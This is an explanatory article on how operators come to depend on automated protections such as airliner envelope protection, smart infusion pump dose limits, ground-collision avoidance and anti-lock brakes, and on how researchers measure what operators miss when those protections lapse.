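# Operator reliance on automated protections, and what happens when the protections lapse

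## What automated limits do and what it means to rely on them

An automated protection is a device or program that blocks or warns against actions outside set limits. Flight computers on many airliners keep the aircraft from stalling. Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate, can stop a nurse from starting an overdose. Software that warns a commander that a proposed strike may be unlawful is also an automated protection.

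There are good reasons to want such devices, though the case is weaker for infusion pumps than for airliners. Airbus (2023) reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners, which have these protections. That figure comes from a manufacturer, and the newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (2021), an investigation by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), found too little evidence to judge whether the pumps reduce medication errors.

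Operators, the people who work with an automated protection, come to depend on it, but protections sometimes break, disengage or do not cover the case at hand. How much such a lapse matters depends first on the kind of limit. A hard limit is a bound the operator cannot pass without changing the input or the mode of the system. A soft limit is a warning the operator can override.

### One pull on the stick, two control laws

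A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. Raising the nose increases both the angle and the lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops sharply, which is called a stall.

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers instead of moving the control surfaces through a direct mechanical link. The computers move the surfaces on the wings and tail according to a set of rules called the control law. Airbus aircraft usually fly in normal law, which includes envelope protection. This means the computers keep angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load factor (the multiple of gravity that the structure bears) within fixed limits.

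Suppose the crew get a warning that they are about to hit a hillside, and the pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there. In normal law the nose comes up and the angle of attack increases. The protection engages at a first threshold, AlphaProt. As the angle nears its permitted maximum, a linked function called alpha floor sets the engines to full thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers. The angle then stops at AlphaMax, a little short of the stall, even with the stick still fully back. If the engines cannot sustain level flight at that angle, the aircraft descends but does not stall. The pilot gets the best climb the wing can produce without having to judge how close it is to stalling. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes this as a "safety net" and tells crews to rely on it in an emergency, with full back stick "as necessary, without any limitation".

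After certain failures, the computers revert to a reduced set of rules called alternate law. On the Airbus A330, disagreement between airspeed measurements can cause this change. The computers normally use the middle value of three measurements. If one strays from the other two, they discard it and average the remaining pair. If that pair then disagrees, they reject both and change to alternate law. According to Airbus, the protections remain after any single system failure, but some or all may be lost after several. One cause can produce several failures, as when ice crystals block more than one speed probe at once.

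In pitch, the stick works in alternate law much as it did before, so the pilot gets little hint of the change when starting to pull back. As the pull continues, the angle of attack grows, and the computers no longer stop it. A warning has replaced the hard limit: a synthetic voice calls "STALL, STALL", followed by a cricket sound, and a light comes on. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the angle of attack that triggers this warning is only about 1.5 degrees above the ordinary one. If the pilot keeps pulling, the wing stalls. The warning stops when all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, even if the wing is still stalled, because the computers then treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

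The habit that saves the aircraft in normal law can therefore crash it in alternate law. For this reason, Airbus also instructs crews to begin the stall recovery procedure immediately whenever a stall warning sounds, because the warning may mean that the aircraft has reverted to a law without protection.

Designers choose whether an operator can override a limit. On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavier as the pilot pushes against the limit, but the pilot can exceed it with enough force.

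### A tenfold dose, with the drug library and without it

Early infusion pumps let users set only a flow rate, in millilitres per hour. At the end of the 20th century, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, manufacturers added software that checks doses. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, report that the share of US hospitals using these "smart" pumps rose from 44% in 2007 to 72.9% in 2013. The software checks doses against a drug library, which is a list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits that each hospital usually draws up for itself.

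ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, lists the steps for programming such a pump by hand. The nurse selects the clinical area, then the drug and its concentration, then enters the patient's weight if the dose depends on it. Next comes either the dose rate or the flow rate, and the pump works out the other. Last comes the total volume or the duration. For a drug that doctors order per kilogram per minute, the calculation in the middle is:

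flow rate (mL/hour) = dose (mcg/kg/minute) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (mcg/mL)

Suppose a doctor orders 5 mcg/kg/minute for a 70 kg patient. The bag holds 1,600 mcg per millilitre, so the correct flow rate is about 13.1 mL/hour. The hospital has set a soft maximum of 10 mcg/kg/minute and a hard maximum of 20. The nurse types 50 instead of 5.

With the library on, the pump compares 50 with the limits for that drug and blocks the infusion. The nurse has to enter an acceptable value, and will probably notice the mistake as she does. If she had typed 15, the pump would have shown a soft warning, which she could confirm to continue.

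With the library off, she enters a flow rate herself. If she types 131 instead of 13.1, the pump has no drug name or limits to check the number against, so it runs at 131 mL/hour. The patient receives ten times the intended dose until somebody notices. Staff do work this way. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cites a 2016 study in its *Sentinel Event Alert 63* in which bypassing the smart pump or its library made up about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations.

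*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff in a neonatal unit tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times between 2014 and 2016, in some cases by many times the permitted dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts by hand and judged 15 to be true discrepancies; the other five could be explained by staff running fluid quickly through the line before use. Soft maximum warnings appeared 10,168 times, and staff overrode 8,075 of them, or about 79%. Many of those overrides may have been clinically right, but a limit that staff override this often offers a much weaker guarantee than a hard limit, which they cannot override.

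Both kinds of limit check only that the dose falls within a range, not that it matches the doctor's order, and the range has to be wide enough for very different patients. In one case reported by ECRI, a resident believed that a patient was receiving the sedative propofol at 30 mcg/kg/minute. Someone had programmed the pump for 30 mL/hour, which delivered 87 mcg/kg/minute, nearly three times as much. Husch and colleagues surveyed infusions across a whole hospital that used ordinary pumps and found 37 with the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of those errors. The study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites this result as a caution.

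### Compliance and reliance

*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) proposed that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. Compliance means acting when a warning sounds, as when a nurse stops at a pump's warning. Reliance means taking the absence of a warning or block as a sign that all is well, as when a nurse skips a check because the pump gave no warning. Meyer based this proposal on an experiment in which students sorted visual signals in a task that resembled running a production plant, with the help of an indicator that either warned or did not. He varied how valid the warnings were. The students only partly adjusted to this, and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

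Compliance is easy to observe because the operator must respond to each warning and the pump's log records the response, but reliance leaves no such record. Suppose two nurses each start 1,000 infusions without an alert. One compares every setting with the doctor's order, and the other presses start because the pump is silent. If 999 of the settings are correct, the log shows no difference between the nurses for those infusions. The first nurse corrects the one wrong setting before starting. The second starts the wrong dose, which the log records as an ordinary infusion, and nothing visible happens at the bedside until the patient's condition changes.

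Real logs miss errors that don't trigger an alarm. Clinicians told ECRI that entries in the wrong field of the pump's screen happen fairly often, yet staff rarely report them and the pumps' periodic reports do not show them. A hospital could have a perfect record of how its staff respond to alarms and still not know what they do when no alarm sounds.

A pilot who pulls the stick fully back in normal law is relying on the protection as the manufacturer intends. Reliance becomes a problem when operators keep depending on a protection that has lapsed, or expect a protection to prevent something it never covered.

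### Complacency, automation bias and behavioural adaptation

Three further terms describe how protections affect people. Writers often don't distinguish between them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, for instance, use "automation bias" for over-reliance in general, including reduced vigilance. Keeping the terms separate is useful because each describes a different thing the operator does.

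Complacency means that an operator checks less than the situation warrants because they trust the automation to check. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried out the company's Autopilot driving system and wrote in an email that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Researchers disagree about whether complacency explains such lapses or is only a name for them.

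Automation bias occurs when an operator relies on an automated cue instead of seeking out and judging information themselves. The cue may be wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation system past a sign that closes the road. Kahn and colleagues describe how managers at the UK Post Office accepted an accounting program's false reports of shortfalls despite substantial contrary evidence, and how 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted. An operator can also make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not point it out.

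Behavioural adaptation is a change in what the operator attempts. A driver whose car brakes by itself may follow the car ahead more closely. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues has found that drivers take risks they would not take without automation. Such a driver may be watching the road with full attention and reading every instrument correctly, but the safety margin has still shrunk because the driver has used the protection to go faster or follow more closely. Designers sometimes want this effect. No sensible pilot would hold a full pull without the computers, and the protection in normal law exists partly to make that manoeuvre possible.

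### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers plants where machines run the process and people stand by to take over. She observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave that same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

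Operators need regular practice to keep the skills for taking over from automation. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, in few actions. After a long period of only monitoring, the same person may overshoot, set the process swinging, and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades as well, since people readily recall only what they use often. Operators who have only been monitoring also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they face a harder task than usual with weakened skills.

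Asking the operator to watch the automation does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer was installed because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time either. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

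She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. A trial of a new protection with experienced staff may therefore show better results than the same system will produce ten years later. She also argued that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

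The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, mostly of process control, and does not measure how fast skills decay. It also concerns automation that does the whole job, whereas a protection leaves the ordinary work with the operator. Pilots in normal law still fly by hand, and nurses still program pumps. They lose only practice at staying within the limit without help, but that is the skill they need when the protection is missing.

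### Three ways a protection can be missing

How well an operator can cope without a protection depends a good deal on whether they know that it has gone.

In an announced lapse, the system reports the loss of protection. When an aircraft changes to alternate law, for example, a message appears and the markings on the flight displays change. The crew can in principle adjust at once, but they may have to do so amid other alarms, with little practice, and in a manoeuvre they have already begun.

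In a silent lapse, a protection stops working and the system does not report it. NursingCenter (2018) describes a nurse giving the sedative dexmedetomidine who entered the pump's protected menu but chose a calculator function instead of selecting the drug from the library. This turned off the dose check, and nothing on the screen showed that it was off. She then selected minutes when the order was per hour. The pump gave no warning, so to her it looked the same as a pump that had checked the dose and found no problem. It ran for several hours at 148 mL/hour instead of 2.5, about sixty times too fast, but the patient was not harmed.

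An assumed protection is one that operators believe they have, although nobody built it or it does not cover the case. In November 2018, doctors in three critical care units of one English hospital trust each gave an extra dose of the painkiller fentanyl through a smart pump with its drug library in use. In the first case, the doctor intended 25 mcg and the patient received about 600. The pump was working, but its limits apply to the dose it calculates from the concentration someone has entered. If the syringe is ten times as strong as the entered concentration, the patient receives ten times the dose on the screen, while the screen shows a permitted dose.

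HSSIB traced the error to decisions made well before the pumps reached the wards. The trust's pharmacist had originally set one fentanyl concentration for all three units. During testing, two senior nurses pointed out that one unit used a different strength, and the trust dropped the standard, so staff had to enter the concentration themselves. Doctors were left out of the training plan on the assumption that they only prescribe drugs and nurses give them. Staff noticed all three overdoses quickly, and no patient suffered serious harm. The trust then wrote a corrected library with one standard concentration, but problems with many of the hospital's network ports delayed loading it onto the pumps.

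## Finding out whether operators lean on a limit

Before an airline or hospital can plan for the loss of a protection, it has to find out what its staff expect that protection to do. Staff can rely on a limit in two ways, and either can happen without the other. They may attempt more, as when a pilot flies slower or lower because the computers will correct a misjudgement. Or they may check less, as when a nurse stops comparing an infusion pump's screen with the doctor's order.

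Recorders can capture changes in what operators attempt, through their speeds, heights and following distances, but skipped checks usually leave no trace. Most of the evidence on both comes from accident files and from asking people. Road-safety researchers have also run experiments in which they assigned a protection at random.

### Counting dependence in accident files

Aviation authorities call the problem automation dependency. A working paper for the Assembly of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, asked the agency to find out how widespread the problem is and how airlines can make sure pilots can still fly by hand. Accident files are an obvious place to start, but any count depends heavily on who classifies the cases.

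Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents, drawing on a 1996 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) review and the agency's accident summaries. Only two of the short descriptions mention over-reliance or overconfidence, those of a DC-10 in New York in 1984 and an Airbus A320 at Habsheim in 1988. A coder with a broader definition would add more. At Miami in 1972, the crew of an L-1011 were absorbed in a landing-gear problem when a light force on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold, and they did not hear the altitude alert. In 1985, the autopilot of a 747 near San Francisco compensated for a loss of engine power until it reached the limits of its control, and the aircraft dived after the captain disconnected it. Both crews had left the automation to hold the aircraft steady, but that does not show that they checked less because they trusted it.

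Even an undisputed count of accidents involving dependence on automation would not show whether dependence makes accidents more likely, unless it could be compared with ordinary flights. Suppose reviewers find dependence in 10 of 50 accidents. If crews depend on automation just as much in a fifth of ordinary flights, the accident count is no evidence that dependence is dangerous. The FAA estimates that crews use automation for 90% of flight time, so it will be present in most accidents whether or not it contributed to them.

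A working group of the FAA and the airline industry did have ordinary flights to compare with. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Flight Path Management (Expanded Version)*, describes its preliminary findings, which Kathy Abbott of the FAA presented at a safety seminar. The group had reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, 734 incident reports submitted by pilots, and observations from the flight decks of 9,165 normal flights. Investigators had identified a manual handling error as a factor in slightly more than 60% of the accidents. Observers saw such errors on about 25% of the normal flights. If the normal flights are typical of all flights, the relative risk is:

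(0.60 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.75) = 4.5

A flight with a manual handling error was therefore about four and a half times as likely to end in an accident as a flight without one. This figure is rough because investigators who know an aircraft has crashed look for errors differently from an observer on a routine flight.

A comparison group can also reverse a first impression, such as the impression that malfunctions are a leading danger. About 15% of the accidents involved a malfunction, but slightly over 30% of the normal flights had a malfunction or carried equipment already listed as out of service. Malfunctions were present in over half of the major incidents, so the result also depends on which events the reviewers count.

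Rosenkrans gives no such comparison for over-reliance. Abbott said that pilots "sometimes abdicated too much responsibility to the automated system". She attributed this partly to insufficient training and experience, and partly to airline policies that favour automation and so suggest a lack of trust in pilots. A crew that rarely flies by hand may therefore be following company rules. The group also found failures of cross-verification, in which pilots do not properly check entries or actions against each other, in more than half of the accidents it selected. Without the figure for normal flights, this does not show whether the crews who crashed checked less than others.

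### The disputed case of Habsheim

On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew a newly delivered A320 with 130 passengers on board over the airfield at Habsheim, in eastern France, during an air show. According to Code7700's *Case Study Air France 296*, they planned two passes, the first at low speed and 100 feet with the landing gear down, and the second at high speed. On the first pass the aircraft flew into trees, and three passengers died.

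The FAA's 1996 reviewers suggested "possible overconfidence in the envelope protection features" of the A320. This is plausible because the slow pass displayed what those features made possible. The captain, Michel Asseline, later wrote that Airbus test pilots had emphasized the capability at the aircraft's public demonstrations. If so, other pilots may have learned what to expect from those demonstrations.

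A slow aircraft whose wing is already at its maximum angle of attack needs more thrust to clear an obstacle, and jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle. Alpha floor, the function that adds thrust automatically, does not operate very close to the ground, and the crew can disable it.

The official commission explained the crash without mentioning overconfidence. Its conclusion, which the Aviation Safety Network and the accident archive BAAA reproduce, lists these conditions: the aircraft flew lower than the surrounding obstacles, it was flying very slowly and decelerating towards its maximum angle of attack, its engines were at idle, and the crew applied go-around power late. The commission added that if the descent below 100 feet was not deliberate, the crew may not have taken proper account of the sights and sounds that should have indicated their height.

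These two explanations concern different parts of the flight. The decision to fly slowly with the nose high could be behavioural adaptation, although pilots flew slow display passes long before envelope protection existed. The crew may have descended below the treetops because they misjudged their height, which requires no belief about the protection. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing what the crew expected the aircraft to do if they had to climb away. The four conditions cover only the aircraft's movements, so Habsheim remains a possible example of overconfidence in a protection and a poor basis for estimating how common such overconfidence is.

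### Asking fighter pilots about a system that pulls up for them

The US Air Force has asked pilots directly about its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which is in service. The system takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and flies it upwards. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that pilots fly working aircraft into the ground when they become disoriented or lose consciousness under high acceleration. An unconscious pilot cannot decide to rely on the system, so any adaptation has to come earlier, when the pilot chooses how low or how hard to fly.

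In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), the same researchers found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not interrupting ordinary flying, on its escape manoeuvre resembling what a pilot would choose, and on training that let them see it work. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer field study. In a separate online survey of 142 operational pilots, trust varied with the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

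These findings explain more about why pilots accept Auto-GCAS than about how they fly with it. A pilot who trusts the system completely can keep the same minimum height as before, while one who slightly distrusts it can still fly lower, reasoning that some protection is better than none. The qualities that earn trust may also encourage dependence. Pilots have few chances to notice whether a system is still working if it never interferes in normal flying, and a convincing demonstration shows them how late it can step in and still save the aircraft.

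A study's purpose also affects its questions. *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, an announcement from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, says the team hoped to reduce whatever undermines "trust calibration", the match between how far people trust a system and how far they should. That aim covers both too much trust and too little. But the announcement also describes the researchers as working to improve trust in autonomous systems and reliance on them, and it celebrates the first F-16 that Auto-GCAS saved, over Syria. A pilot might hesitate to tell such a team that he now leaves himself smaller safety margins.

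Pilots also cannot report changes they have not noticed. The FAA's 1996 reviewers found lack of mode awareness (the crew not knowing what the automation was doing) in only 6% of reports. They suspected the figure was low because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of". The later working group found manual handling errors in less than 10% of pilots' incident reports, while observers had seen them on about a quarter of normal flights. The two groups of flights were not alike, but the gap is a reason to check interviews against recordings. For Auto-GCAS, that would mean comparing minimum heights, dive angles and pull-up heights on similar training flights before and after squadrons received the system.

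### What nurses expect the equipment to catch

Hospital staff often describe their equipment as a barrier against error, and some may credit it with preventing more errors than it does. In *It's Not Just a System Error*, an interview study in Saudi hospitals, one nurse said the system would not release a medicine until a nurse had scanned it, adding, "It really protects against accidental dosing." Another described scanning the patient's wristband and the medicine's barcode to confirm that they matched. That match alone does not check how much the nurse draws up or what rate she enters into a pump. Some hospitals' systems also check the amount and rate, so an interviewer should ask which dosing errors the nurse expects the scan to stop.

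The nurses in that study also insisted that technology should support their judgement and vigilance, not replace them. No doubt they meant it, but their belief about how nurses should work is weak evidence of what they do at the end of a busy shift.

Surveys have found similarly favourable opinions of smart pumps. *Medication administration errors in the domain of infusion therapy* reports that most of the intensive-care nurses surveyed regarded the pumps' safety technology as important for reducing errors. It also describes earlier work by Montague and colleagues, who found that nurses' trust in the pumps depended partly on working conditions, their own experience with technology, and how reliable, durable and quick to program the pumps were. A pump can be durable and quick to program while its drug library lacks half the drugs on the ward, so trust based on those qualities is a poor guide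 to whether the dose limits work.

Nurses' confidence also exceeds what the research supports. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, a British study, describes the evidence on the effect of dose limits as mixed. It cites American observers who found many infusion errors even where hospitals used smart pumps, though few that could have caused harm. HSSIB concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

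Interviewers can check some of what staff expect against engineers' answers. Giuliano's *From Bedside to Design Bench* describes errors that arise outside the software. Most large-volume pumps in American hospitals push fluid along by squeezing the tubing, and gravity affects how well this works. If a nurse hangs a second bag of medicine too low, the drug flows more slowly than the programmed rate, and some is still in the bag when the pump records the infusion as complete. If she forgets to open the clamp on the second tube, the patient gets none of that drug. A dose limit compares numbers, so it catches neither mistake. An interviewer can describe each situation and ask whether the pump would raise an alarm. A nurse who wrongly says yes is relying on a protection the pump doesn't have.

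These studies asked nurses, but doctors and pharmacists handle orders too. A doctor may expect the order system to catch an allergy, the pharmacist to catch a wrong dose and the nurse to catch whatever remains. The nurse may assume that an order is correct if it has got this far. One of the Saudi nurses described reviewing each order while the software flagged allergies, duplicates and similar drug names. With both checks in place, the doctor has some reason for confidence, and the nurse has some reason to read less closely. Hospitals therefore need to question prescribers and pharmacists separately. In the English fentanyl cases, the doctors left out of the training plan gave the overdoses.

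Somebody has to watch staff to learn whether they check, and the results depend on how the observers count errors. The British researchers noted that published error rates from structured observation range from 18% to 173% of intravenous doses; a rate can exceed 100% because one dose can involve several errors. Because the range is so wide, a hospital learns little by comparing itself with published figures. It learns more by having the same observers use the same checklist before and after it introduces a protection.

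### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Drivers who buy a car with a new safety device may already be more cautious than other drivers, so comparing the two groups does not show how the device affects behaviour. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking in hard braking, so the driver can still steer. The researchers chose them because they had done well in tests but were not yet common. Another study, based on past crashes, had predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

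The accident data from 1981 to 1983 showed no overall difference in crash rates between the two groups, although the types of crash differed and some later accounts put the rate slightly higher for drivers with anti-lock brakes. The team then collected data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, and identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the brakes. These included paying less attention because they felt safer, and overestimating how much safety the brakes gave in certain conditions. The trial of behavioural adaptation therefore found changes in checking and mistaken beliefs about what the protection covers, as well as bolder driving.

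### Risk homeostasis and its limits

Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested a prediction of risk homeostasis theory. The psychologist Gerald Wilde, who developed the theory, proposed that people have a target level of risk, set by what they gain and lose from acting boldly or cautiously. They adjust their behavior to keep the risk they perceive near that target, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating. If better brakes make driving feel safer, drivers go faster or pay less attention until it feels as risky as before. Under this theory, accident rates fall for good only if something lowers the risk people are willing to accept, such as a reward for driving without accidents.

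One strength of the theory is that it only requires drivers to respond to how risky the road feels, not to calculate anything. It also explains how a device can work on a test track, where a professional follows instructions, and then fail in traffic, where drivers choose their own speed. Finally, it predicted that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents, which engineers would have found surprising, and a randomized trial confirmed this.

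That result does not establish full compensation, however. One can express the share of a safety benefit that behaviour cancels as:

share offset = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ reduction expected if behaviour stayed the same)

If brakes are expected to cut crashes by 12% but cut them by only 4%, behaviour has offset two thirds of the expected benefit. Risk homeostasis requires behaviour to offset all of it, at least in the long run. A trial needs a great many crashes to distinguish a full offset from a two-thirds offset. It would need roughly 1,500 crashes in each group even to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10% reduction, on the usual assumption that crashes occur independently. With fewer crashes, a trial can easily miss a real but modest benefit.

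Crash rates can also stay level for reasons other than adaptation. TRL, a British transport laboratory, found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they understood the system. Its researchers suggested that physical differences might explain part of this, since the system activates only when a driver brakes hard. If so, these drivers lost the benefit of the system without taking extra risks.

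NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, measured drivers' behaviour directly and found no adaptation to anti-lock brakes. Volunteers drove six instrumented cars for two months each, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The type of brake made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. One month may be too short for habits to change, and a driver who never brakes hard may barely notice which system the car has. But the result counts against the idea that people adjust promptly and fully to any protection.

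*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) concluded from earlier work that adaptation can partly or completely offset a safety measure, and that little was known about which features of a measure cause it. James Hedlund, an American road-safety specialist, later proposed that people adapt when they know the measure is there, it affects them, they have something to gain by changing, and they are free to change. For example, a driver can feel anti-lock brakes working through the pedal, but will probably never notice a stronger door frame.

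Hedlund's conditions also help to predict which kind of reliance to look for. Airline pilots know about envelope protection, but company procedures largely fix their speeds and heights, so they have little room to attempt more. A display pilot or a fighter pilot at low level has far more freedom. A pump's dose limit gives a nurse no reason to give larger doses, but relying on it could save her time, so a hospital should expect any adaptation to appear mainly in what she checks.

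### What to ask and which records to inspect

Questions with a right answer are more useful than general questions about trust. The organisation should ask every group that uses the protection these questions before it enters service and again after several months, when habits have had time to form.

- Describe a specific error, such as a tenfold rate entered with the drug library off, and ask whether the equipment would block it, warn or do nothing. Put the same question to the engineer or pharmacist who set the limits, and compare the answers.
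- Ask what the operator would do differently tomorrow if the protection were out of service. Someone who answers "I'd check the rate against the order" may not be checking it today.
- Ask how the operator would know that the protection was off.
- Ask who else would catch a mistake, then ask that person whether they look for it.
- Ask which checks colleagues skip when they are busy. People often describe other people's shortcuts more freely than their own.

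The records should cover ordinary work as well as accidents and alarms.

- Flight or vehicle recordings from before and after the change show whether people now operate closer to the limit. Compare similar flights or journeys.
- Logs of blocked entries and activations need a denominator, such as every 1,000 infusions or flight hours, and the date of every change to the limits.
- Spot checks that compare running infusions with the doctors' orders find errors that fall within the permitted range and so never trigger an alert.
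- Giuliano recommends that nurses report problems and document near misses. These reports are good for finding out what can go wrong, but too incomplete to show how often it does.
- Company policies show whether staff use the automation by choice or because they have to, and training records show who never learned what it covers.
- If the equipment arrives in stages, draw lots to decide which units receive it first, and observe the units that are still waiting in the same way. They provide the comparison group that accident files lack.

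## Measuring what operators miss when a protection is withdrawn

Interviews and routine records can suggest that staff have stopped checking, but they rarely show how many errors would get through if the protection failed. An experiment can. Researchers give people a task in which an automated aid points out problems, let them get used to it, and then have the aid stay silent when a real problem occurs. A comparison group faces the same problems and never has the aid. The result is:

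cost of relying on the aid = share missed when it fails silently − share missed by people without it

A count of what operators miss after losing an aid means little unless it is compared with what operators who never had the aid miss. A comparison with operators whose aid still works measures something else, because the difference then includes the help the aid gives them.

### Missed events in simulated flight

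*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the simplest tests of this kind, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a program that simulated part of a pilot's work. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the right button before the gauge returned to normal.

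Half the students also had an automated monitor, which announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that it could miss events or give wrong directions, but said that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students who had the monitor missed 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%, so relying on the monitor raised the miss rate by about 38 percentage points. On six other events, the monitor gave a direction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 65% of the time, and all but one followed it at least once.

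The 3% probably slightly understates the unaided students' errors, because any button press on the six critical events counted as noticing, even a wrong one. On the 88 ordinary events, only the correct response counted, and the unaided students got about 82% right. But Skitka scored both groups the same way, so this does not explain the gap between them.

The monitor still improved results overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that tracked only the total would overlook the new errors. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how often it fails and how serious the missed events are, so the decision requires a break-even calculation.

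These students thought the monitor announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, which suggests that they didn't simply trust it too much. They also got no obvious benefit from leaving the gauges to it. They followed the moving target no better than the unaided students and found the work just as difficult.

The consistency of an aid's performance also seems to matter. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

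After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a constant level were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in performance. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught malfunctions efficiently however reliable the automation was. These comparisons are between different kinds of automation, so they do not show how much people would have missed without any. They suggest that a ten-minute trial, or one in which staff have no other work, could make a protection look safer than it is.

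Students in a laboratory have less training than professionals and much less at stake. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested airline pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The simulated flights gave the pilots chances to overlook something the automation had missed, or to follow the automation when it was wrong.

Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. Because the study did not compare pilots with and without automation, it cannot show how much relying on the aid harms performance.

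Some pilots also "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see but that were absent. This is a problem for anyone investigating a lapse through interviews, because a pilot can sincerely report having confirmed a warning against the instruments when the instruments showed no sign of it.

### Prescribing with alerts that were right, missing or wrong

Clinical decision support is software in a medical record system that warns or advises staff while they order or give care. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when its alerts fail. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. For each of nine imaginary patients, each student prescribed from a list of requested medicines that included one clearly unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated most of these prescribing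 errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

The software gave no alerts for three of the patients, and the students knew this. It correctly flagged the unsafe medicine for three others. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

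| Alerts | Cases in which students prescribed the unsafe medicine | Cases in which students wrongly left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None, and students knew it | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students made without them. When the alerts were wrong, however, relying on them raised the rate at which students prescribed the unsafe medicine by 28.7 percentage points, from 49.1% with no alerts to 77.8%.

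The part of the experiment with the alerts off resembles an announced lapse, because the students knew they were off. The part with wrong alerts resembles a silent lapse. The software didn't help the students find the unsafe medicine in either part, but they did better when they knew they had to find it themselves.

The size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. Every case with a missing alert also had a false one, and a student who had just dealt with the false alert may have thought the patient's problem was solved. Software that misses errors but gives no false alerts could do less harm. But the alerts failed in half of the cases where they were on, and nobody used them long enough to form a habit. Lyell and colleagues note that people are worse at catching failures when automation is highly accurate, so staff who have used good software for years might miss more. Experienced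 doctors would probably catch more errors without help than students did.

Neither interrupting the students nor giving them longer lists with more information about the patient made a significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 finding that people monitor automation well when they have nothing else to do, but the tasks may be too different to compare. Watching a display takes little effort for someone who is free to look, whereas checking a prescription means searching a reference and reasoning about the patient. Even the short lists may have been hard for the students, since without alerts they missed nearly half of the errors on short and long lists alike.

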